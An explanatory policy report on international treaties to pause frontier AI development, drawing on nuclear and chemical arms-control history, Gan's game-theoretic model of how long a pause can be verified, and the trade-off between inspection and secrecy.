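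The two designs differ most on research. Plan A makes research public so that outsiders can spot danger and dozens of companies can catch up, which removes the reward for a secret lead. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one critic argued that openness could be disastrous if somebody published an algorithm that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and he wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. A defender of the plan answered that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could secretly run it, and neither could tell whether the other had. The people who wrote Plan A added that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would damage public debate about the risks.

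Whether a breakthrough algorithm should be published or kept secret depends on how much computing power it would need. If it still needed a very large data centre, publication would do limited harm, because inspectors would be watching the data centres. If a few hundred chips were enough, publication would make the algorithm usable by groups that no inspector could find, while secrecy would confine the problem to two governments.

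### The record of the inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was in Iraq. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and checked the material Iraq had declared. Iraq was also working on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site, and the agency learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in states that accept it.

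The agency did better in North Korea, where its inspectors caught the cheating in good time, but governments could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two concealed waste sites. When the agency demanded access in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It left in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite Security Council sanctions.

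The chemical weapons inspectorate's one very large success was verifying, by July 2023, the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. These stockpiles totalled more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. This shows that great powers will admit inspectors and destroy weapons under supervision, at least when they no longer much want the weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention failed most clearly in Syria, which joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectorate blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. In the convention's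 first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, which the MIRI draft would rely on to check suspicious sites.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Both inspectorates have been good at verifying what states declared but much less successful at finding what they hid. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same weakness, on a larger scale. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared facilities, whereas the MIRI draft would probably cover more than 10,000 data centres. The same number of chips can also train a better model as algorithms improve, whereas enriched uranium does not become more powerful each year.

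The International Atomic Energy Agency also has little experience with the cases that would be hardest for an AI treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons, and the agency mainly inspects states that agreed not to have them. An AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China themselves. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, and the first START treaty allowed hundreds of on-site inspections in its early years. But when the United States concluded that Russia was violating the 1987 treaty, it eventually withdrew, in 2019, and a similar withdrawal from an AI treaty would restart the race to develop AI.

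An AI treaty might also have less room for failure. Nuclear non-proliferation has lasted even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one. They write that precedents show such measures are politically feasible, but not that they would be effective for AI.

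### Have major powers ever given up something irreplaceable?

Most of the precedents in the MIRI draft fit Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that major powers have never clearly restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and navies built more cruisers and submarines. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so both sides could keep similar ones on ships and aircraft. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them, and armies had many other ways to disable soldiers. Russia and the United States destroyed their chemical weapons but kept their nuclear ones.

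The nuclear test bans come closest to an exception, because they restricted the development of a weapon that had no substitute. A 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and a 1974 treaty capped their underground tests at 150 kilotons. But the superpowers already had large arsenals and could keep improving them with smaller tests. A cap on AI might be acceptable on similar terms, since states could keep using their existing models. It would be harder to accept if a government believed that the next system would make all existing ones obsolete.

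The claim therefore holds, although it covers few cases, because very few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable. Scher and colleagues would also say that superintelligence is different, because a state gives up no advantage by forgoing a technology that would probably escape its makers' control. This argument is reasonable, but relying on it is risky. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of the ban on such weapons, even though germs can also infect the side that uses them.

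### Who wants a slowdown

In September 2026 some of the people building frontier AI began to call for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He argues that slowing down for a year or two would give researchers time to make models much safer.

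His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles to coordination between competitors.
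3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

This is much less than either treaty design asks for. Amodei wants to pace training rather than halt it, and says a coordinated approach could preserve America's lead. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their agreement would give up that lead. A Chinese official has little reason to help slow the race on Amodei's terms if China would remain behind. The first step could still help a later treaty, because evaluators who already worked inside the companies would know what to look for. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes principles for domestic legislation and lists Anthropic's own voluntary measures.

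Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's pace could benefit the leading company, so the case for having governments set it is strong even if Amodei is sincere.

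In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes an international pact that does not depend on goodwill. The two countries would agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident that the other is constrained too. Governments might agree to such a pact more readily than to an immediate halt. Scher and colleagues would reply that a warning might come too late, since developers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. The pact would also need inspectors, because the first warning signs would probably appear inside a laboratory.

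Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismissed the fears behind Plan A. Kokotajlo told the outlet that his group was "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted to avoid the risks so that people could enjoy the benefits. Most governments have not yet taken a position on designs this detailed, but statements since September from the two that matter most show little interest in limits of any kind.

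Before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the two would agree on little about AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was only slightly more hopeful, advising readers not to count the two leaders out. The meeting produced no limit on what either country may build.

### The politics the designers assume

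Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They assume it would appear if leaders came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10% chance should be enough. American and Chinese leaders would have to come to believe this at about the same time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

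Leaders would also have to value safety above several of their current priorities. The United States would give up its lead in AI and let foreign inspectors into its most valuable companies. China would have to open its chip factories and accept American officials in its laboratories. Both would need to be ready to attack a state that refused to stop, and to stay committed through changes of government for as long as alignment research took.

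Because so much has to change, Scher and colleagues propose building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Like Barnett and Scher, they also recommend that states start tracking chips now. The dialogue agreed in September could be a first step under their plan, although neither government has described it that way.

Plan A relies on public opinion to move governments. In its scenario, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 US presidential election because voters worry about their jobs and about machines that design their own successors. The new administration reaches a deal with China the following year. Plan A concedes that this happens "only in the nick of time", a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If the public became alarmed a year or two later than in the scenario, it might be too late to negotiate.

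## How long an agreement leaves to answer cheating

Both treaty designs rely on governments acting before a secret advance becomes decisive. American officials faced a similar problem in May 1989, while negotiating the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. An interagency group assessing how to verify the treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. A month later, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser was still asking whether a treaty with "inherent verification uncertainties" suited American interests (Scowcroft 1989, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

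The United States never expected to catch every arms control violation. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) says that the standard in the 1970s was to be highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. START made that standard fairly easy to meet, because both sides would keep large nuclear forces and only large-scale cheating would matter. *Verifying START*, published by the Arms Control Association, expressed little doubt that the United States could detect cheating on that scale. An AI agreement has less margin for error if a single hidden data centre could change the strategic balance.

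In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models how much time a state would have to respond to cheating. Gan considers two states that pause AI development and calculates how long each would keep preferring the agreement to a race.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Suppose again that state A is six months ahead of state B. If A halts and B carries on, Gan estimates that B will take 12 months to catch up, rather than six. This is because B's progress comes partly from its own research and partly from *diffusion*, the knowledge that reaches B from A. Diffusion slows as B catches up, because B has less left to learn from A.

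A simplified version shows how this works. Treat A's lead as six steps, and suppose that B was moving one step a month before the halt, with 0.2 of a step coming from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. After A halts, B's own research continues at the same speed, but diffusion closes only about 13% of the remaining gap each month. B covers 4.1 steps in the first six months and needs about six more months for the last 1.9. If diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and starts out u times as fast as B's own research, then

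catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Setting u = 4 and δ = 0.133 gives 12.1 months. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and as AI helps with the work.

The 12 months are an assumption. The AI Futures Project had suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan worked backwards from these figures to get the amount of diffusion, 81% of B's initial progress, but nobody has measured the real share.

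### What A can achieve alone

A could therefore pause for up to a year without being overtaken, and use the time for safety research. It could also slow down instead of stopping, but to stay ahead, its research would have to move at least as fast as B's, which in Gan's example runs at 13% of A's full speed. Research has diminishing returns, so A could manage this with less than 1% of its compute. But if A devoted only 0.5% of its compute to research, B would overtake it after about 20 months.

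In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both states race at full speed. It falls to 29% if state A pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if state B pauses too. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first state to finish developing its AI somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79% risk, compared with 99% for a race.

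Some domestic safety rules could increase the global risk while B is racing. Gan tests a ceiling on the monthly risk that A's developers may take. The ceiling makes A's programme safer but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows A down mainly near the end, when both states have very capable and dangerous systems. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the global risk to 41%. The choice of rule therefore matters for plans like Amodei's, which begin with limits in democracies.

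A can also make its lead last longer. Halving diffusion, for instance through better laboratory security, adds 2.9 months to B's catch-up time. Slowing B's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds 1.5 months.

### What each state stands to gain

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find out whether the two states would keep a joint pause. Surviving is worth 1 to a state, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If neither state pulls ahead, each expects half the control, which is worth 2 and brings its total to 3.

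| Outcome for a state | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause (C) | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the other does not respond (T) | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance (R) | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances (S) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe times the value, minus the cost. For cooperation, that is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

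Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

### Too little monitoring and too much

Monitoring can change this calculation if a state that discovers cheating restarts its own programme. The cheater then gets only the 1.0 from a contested race. Let *m* be the average number of findings inspectors would make each month if a state cheated, and let *w* be the response window in months.

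1. The chance that inspectors find nothing during the window is e^(−mw).
2. A cheater can therefore expect e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.
3. Cheating does not pay if this is no more than C, which requires m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.
4. Each state also pays for monitoring, at a cost of η for each unit of m. It will sign only if C − ηm is at least R, which requires m ≤ (C − R) / η.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm in the third step is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Dividing it by a window of 12 months gives a minimum of 0.0319 findings a month. Gan sets η at 27, so the most either state will pay for is 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the minimum is below this maximum, so an agreement is possible.

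At the minimum detection rate needed to deter cheating, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret project, and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the year. Cheating would then have a 68% chance of yielding 3.2 and a 32% chance of yielding 1.0, for an expected value of about 2.5, the same as cooperation.

The less time a state has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring is needed to deter it. If the state has less than 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556), the burden of that monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

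### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The pause stops capability research but not the construction of data centres. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. Neither state's AI improves, so A stays six months ahead, but the later B starts a secret project, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Compute compared with the start | Response window in months | Findings needed a month | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring |
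|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2× | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4× | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8× | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16× | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks by only about half in two years, even though compute grows sixteenfold. This is because research has diminishing returns, so sixteen times the compute makes B's own research four times as fast, and because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

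The window for answering cheating falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both states would be better off racing than paying for the inspections. A government watching only the gap between the two states' AI would get no warning, because the gap would not have changed.

The shrinking window also means that a treaty should not set a single deadline for detecting cheating throughout the pause. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but if it began in month 12, they would find it more than a month after B had overtaken A. Gan suggests deadlines that tighten over time, or an earlier date for restarting development.

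### What would move the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| B has as much compute as A but is still six months behind | Never |
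| A and B are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer. The term requires B to do as much safety research as A, and inspectors check this. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The states will then accept more monitoring but need less of it, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

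Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the necessary window to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months in that case comes from the 36-month pause Gan assumes. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a secret project could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the necessary window is 13.8 months, which is longer than the window A has on the first day.

If B has as much compute as A, it relies on its own research and can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring B then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either state will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

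Emery-Xu and colleagues expected limits to be easiest to agree on while neither side was sure of winning. Gan's results suggest that such an agreement would also be among the hardest to keep, because rivals who are nearly level have little time to respond to each other.

The main example may also make the present situation look better than it is. In it, B's own research is only as productive as 1.7% of A's compute would make it. The American estimates that the United States has seven or nine times as much compute as China would give China 11% to 14% of the American total. If China used its chips equally well, its case would lie between two that Gan calculates, in which the agreement can last 8.0 and 2.5 months. With the ratio of about two to one implied by Wu Hequan's figures, the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper. All these cases keep the six-month research lead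 and Gan's other assumptions.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The baseline result of 18.9 months is far shorter than the 60-month pause in development that Plan A proposes, from 2035 to 2040, but compute would probably grow more slowly under the plan than in Gan's example. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan caps growth in the production of compute at fourfold a year, the same rate at which Gan assumes the total stock will grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the plan in which the stock grows by only 26% to 100% a year from 2034.

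In Gan's main example, compute has grown about ninefold by the time the agreement fails, or about fourfold if the parties are equals. The table gives rough estimates of how long the same growth would take at other rates.

| Growth in compute | Gan's leader and follower | Equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as Gan assumes | 19 months | 12 months |
| Doubling every year | 38 months | 25 months |
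| 58% a year, the middle of Plan A's range | 57 months | 37 months |
| 26% a year | 114 months | 75 months |

At the middle rate, a clear leader and follower could just about keep the agreement for five years, and equally matched parties for about three.

Plan A would bring the United States and China closer to parity. According to Forethought, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the agreement to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Making research public would also remove much of the American lead in algorithms.

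A more serious problem is when the pause starts. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, which leaves a window of 12 months. Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts, at which point AI research runs about ten times as fast on the same compute in Gan's model. Compute also grows before the pause in Plan A, by about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought reports that the AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase in compute to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks.

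If the response window were also two weeks and nothing else changed, inspectors would have to be about fifteen times cheaper than in the main example, according to Gan's formulas. Forethought thinks even taking several days to detect a violation could be too long. Slower growth during the pause therefore helps Plan A much less than starting with a smaller stock of chips would.

Forethought leans towards the opposite of Plan A, at least at first, with governments stopping the production of new AI chips and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the window for answering cheating would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. But software advances could reach hidden projects, as Forethought acknowledges, and would then shorten the window without showing up in a count of chips. Governments could later change course by building more data centres, which would be much easier than destroying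 ones they had already built.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the dates are quite sensitive to those values. If A expects to win 55% of the control in a contested race instead of half, B gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can last only 10.8 months. Each percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe under cooperation adds about two months. The speed of AI progress matters little. When Gan doubles the period in which AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing every human scientist, the date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

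Another assumption is that B gains something important just by catching up with A's paused programme. In Gan's own simulation, A still finishes first after restarting, even if B cheats from the first day and A doesn't respond for three years. B therefore gains from cheating in this simulation only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because B could use it to disable A's data centres. A might still be tempted to cheat, and Gan simply assumes that B would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only 12.4 months.

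In Gan's model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both sides believe what they find. The model includes the resources needed for monitoring but not the security risk of letting a rival inspect. These assumptions make an agreement look easier than it would be. On the other hand, the states in the model choose only once, whereas real governments would deal with each other for years and might cooperate to protect future agreements.

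Even with enough monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium. If A expects B to cheat, A's payoff from waiting is between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on whether inspectors find B's project in time, while its payoff from advancing is certain to be 1.0. Monitoring can make cooperation possible, but each state must still believe that the other will cooperate. Hotlines and advance notices might help with that belief, but they could not replace inspectors.

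Most troubling, a breakout has a 68% chance of succeeding when monitoring is at the minimum. Even with as much monitoring as the states were willing to pay for, the chance at the start of the pause would be 51%. Cutting it to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the most they would pay for. In the model, rational governments do not cheat because the gamble is not quite worth it, but the agreement would offer little protection against a leader who takes the gamble anyway. That might be tolerable for a treaty on ordinary weapons, but not for the one Scher and colleagues want, which would have to prevent every attempt to build superintelligence.

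### Would the other side really restart?

In this model, inspections deter cheating only if A responds to what they find. Suppose inspectors were certain to find B's secret project on its first day, but A would then do nothing. B would still get 3.2 from cheating and 2.5 from cooperating, so even perfect monitoring would not deter B.

With Gan's figures, A would restart, because a contested race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. By restarting, A regains half of the control, which is worth 2 if A survives. Its chance of surviving is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. Extra development reduces that gain by 0.6, and the higher risk of catastrophe lowers the value of survival by 0.2, leaving a net gain of 0.4.

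A's threat to restart fails if a race looks too dangerous. When Gan puts the scenario's own 80% risk into the calculation, the gain from restarting falls from 1.2 to 0.4, which is less than the extra cost of development alone. A would rather wait and hope, and B would know it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If A's programme would carry only a 25% risk at full speed, A would readily restart, but the two sides would gain so little from cooperation that the agreement would fail almost at once.

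This is awkward for people who favour a pause because they think a race would probably be fatal. A government's threat to join a race becomes less believable the more firmly it holds that view. It would need another response, such as sanctions or sabotage, that did not involve building the technology it feared.

American critics of arms control made a similar argument during the Cold War. Woolf writes that many analysts expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it would lack either the military means or the political will. They concluded that the treaties were against American interests no matter how closely the United States monitored Soviet forces. The later failure to stop North Korea from building a bomb gives their argument some support.

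A state that wants its threat to be believed must also be able to restart quickly. It needs to keep its researchers together and its data centres in working order, because in Gan's example a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months. But these preparations would also let it cheat quickly, which may alarm its rival.

Plan A relies on a harsher response, the mutual destruction of computing power. Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the offender could soon rebuild, so both countries would lose much of their economies. China might also end up weaker relative to the United States, because the chips each country held in reserve would survive. Before the attack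 the United States would have about twice as much working compute as China, but it would have about ten times as many reserve chips.

Forethought's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could cause the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. Automated strikes would also be hard to reconcile with what Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

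## What inspection reveals to a rival

In Gan's model, monitoring uses up resources. A state that admits inspectors also gives away information, because people who come to count chips may learn things that would help their own side in a race or a war. A government can therefore have good reason to refuse effective inspections even if it doesn't plan to cheat.

### Why an honest state might keep inspectors out

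Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the proposal for an AI cartel, had studied this problem earlier with the political scientist Andrew Coe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should gain by agreeing on the balance of power that a race would produce and saving the money. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can make cheating visible by giving its rival enough access.

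In their model, state B might build up its arms, and state A wants to prevent that.

1. A rewards B for holding back. If A catches B cheating, it withdraws the reward, and may build up its own arms or attack.
2. If A's spies and satellites are good enough to deter cheating, the two can reach an agreement without inspections.
3. If they are not, B has to let A look more closely, for example by admitting inspectors.
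4. The closer look also shows A other things, such as where B's forces are weak, and so improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race.
5. If A learns enough, it would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the agreement. B foresees this and refuses access.

An agreement with inspections therefore has to satisfy both states at once:

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

Here t is the chance that A would notice cheating in a given period. The lowest chance that would deter B is t_min, and the highest that B can allow before A would rather exploit what it has learned is t_max. If t_min is higher than t_max, no inspection scheme can meet both limits.

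The upper limit depends on what each state could get by breaking the agreement. Suppose that keeping it is worth 100 to the two states together. B could get 30 by expelling the inspectors and arming, and A could get 40 by breaking the agreement without any inside knowledge. The remaining 30 is the most that inspections can safely add to what A could get. Suppose that the amount they add grows in proportion to t, and that deterring B takes at least a 50% chance of detection.

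| What full access would add to A's advantage | Highest t that B can allow | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | Yes, with t anywhere from 50% to 100% |
| 50 | 60% | Yes, with t between 50% and 60% |
| 100 | 30% | No |

In the last case, more inspectors would not help. The states would need a method that caught as much cheating while revealing less.

Deterring B requires closer monitoring if B could arm quickly, if its new weapons would matter a great deal, or if they resemble civilian goods. B can't tolerate as much monitoring if the inspected sites hold other secrets. For instance, inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, but to check a ban on assembling bombs they might have to visit many military bases.

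If access revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because with perfect inspection A would see a breakout at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result is less reassuring for a pause in AI, because A would lose time restarting its own research.

### Palaces, shipyards and missile factories

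Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations over arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that interpretation contributed to the invasion of 2003.

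Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Britain refused inspections. Its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop relying on British protection if it saw how low Britain's stocks were.

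The talks on intermediate-range missiles show how narrowing inspections can help rivals reach agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gates was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than military power, and Soviet politics had changed in other ways by then, so the narrower inspections may explain only part of the success.

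These cases show that the trade-off is real, but Coe and Vaynman selected them, so they do not show how often it was decisive elsewhere. Open societies face it too. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite research concluding that the United States passed up stronger monitoring of the biological weapons ban in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice. The wish to protect secrets may be one reason for that choice.

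### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s came to centre on how many on-site inspections to allow. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. The table combines a chronology in TIME with figures from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

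| Date | Inspections a year that Washington wanted | Inspections a year that Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, but the negotiator said he had mentioned eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

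Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that both seven and three were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the earlier American figure of 20 rested on the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen tremors at random, seven visits would have given them a 7% chance of finding a single secret test, and three visits a 3% chance. They would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so the real chances were better, but the difference between the two offers was small compared with the trouble it caused.

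Soviet leaders worried about what else the inspectors would see. After talking to Khrushchev in July 1962, the American ambassador reported that Khrushchev feared the United States wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness" (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). Khrushchev later confirmed this in his memoirs. By 1961, though, the United States already knew how few long-range missiles he had. The ambassador thought that telling Khrushchev how much American intelligence could see might make disarmament talks easier, since a state has less reason to guard a secret its rival already knows.

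Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site. He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation, and said only that "some arrangement" could deal with it. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the American envoy Harriman reported that Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

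His suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford note that President Eisenhower's officials had valued inspection partly as a way of opening up Soviet society. There were also obstacles on the American side. The military chiefs wanted to go on testing, and conservative Republican senators demanded an ironclad system. New data had also led Washington to exaggerate the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes.

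The treaty signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The omission also let both sides keep improving their weapons by testing underground. A similar AI agreement might limit the building of very large data centres, which satellites can see, without regulating what happens inside them.

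### Daley's agreement to declare large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would promise to announce in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and to let the other side monitor it. National laws would oblige laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical body would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and would ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

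The agreement would offer *reciprocal warning*, meaning that each state learns of the other's large runs early enough to react. Neither would have to slow down. Daley thinks both would want it only if they expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small, temporary lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. They must also expect to gain less from secrecy than they would lose if a surprise forced them into an emergency effort to catch up. Daley assumes these conditions for the sake of argument.

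Even then, three problems could feed on each other.

- **Compliance data contain secrets.** Daley takes this warning from Coe and Vaynman. It matters most where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.
- **Better monitoring can mean better spying.** AI that detects a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's plans from harmless-looking records. A state has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data with the tools of ten years from now.
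- **Politicians decide how much verification is enough.** Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. The technique was real, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way of hiding a training run.

Suppose B lets inspectors see only monthly totals of chip use. Critics in A object that the totals could hide a secret training run, so A asks for daily figures. These show when B's laboratory starts and stops its experiments, and A's analysts use AI to infer when the next model is due. When B finds out, it goes back to monthly totals and the critics in A say they were right, so A's better analytical tool has made agreement harder.

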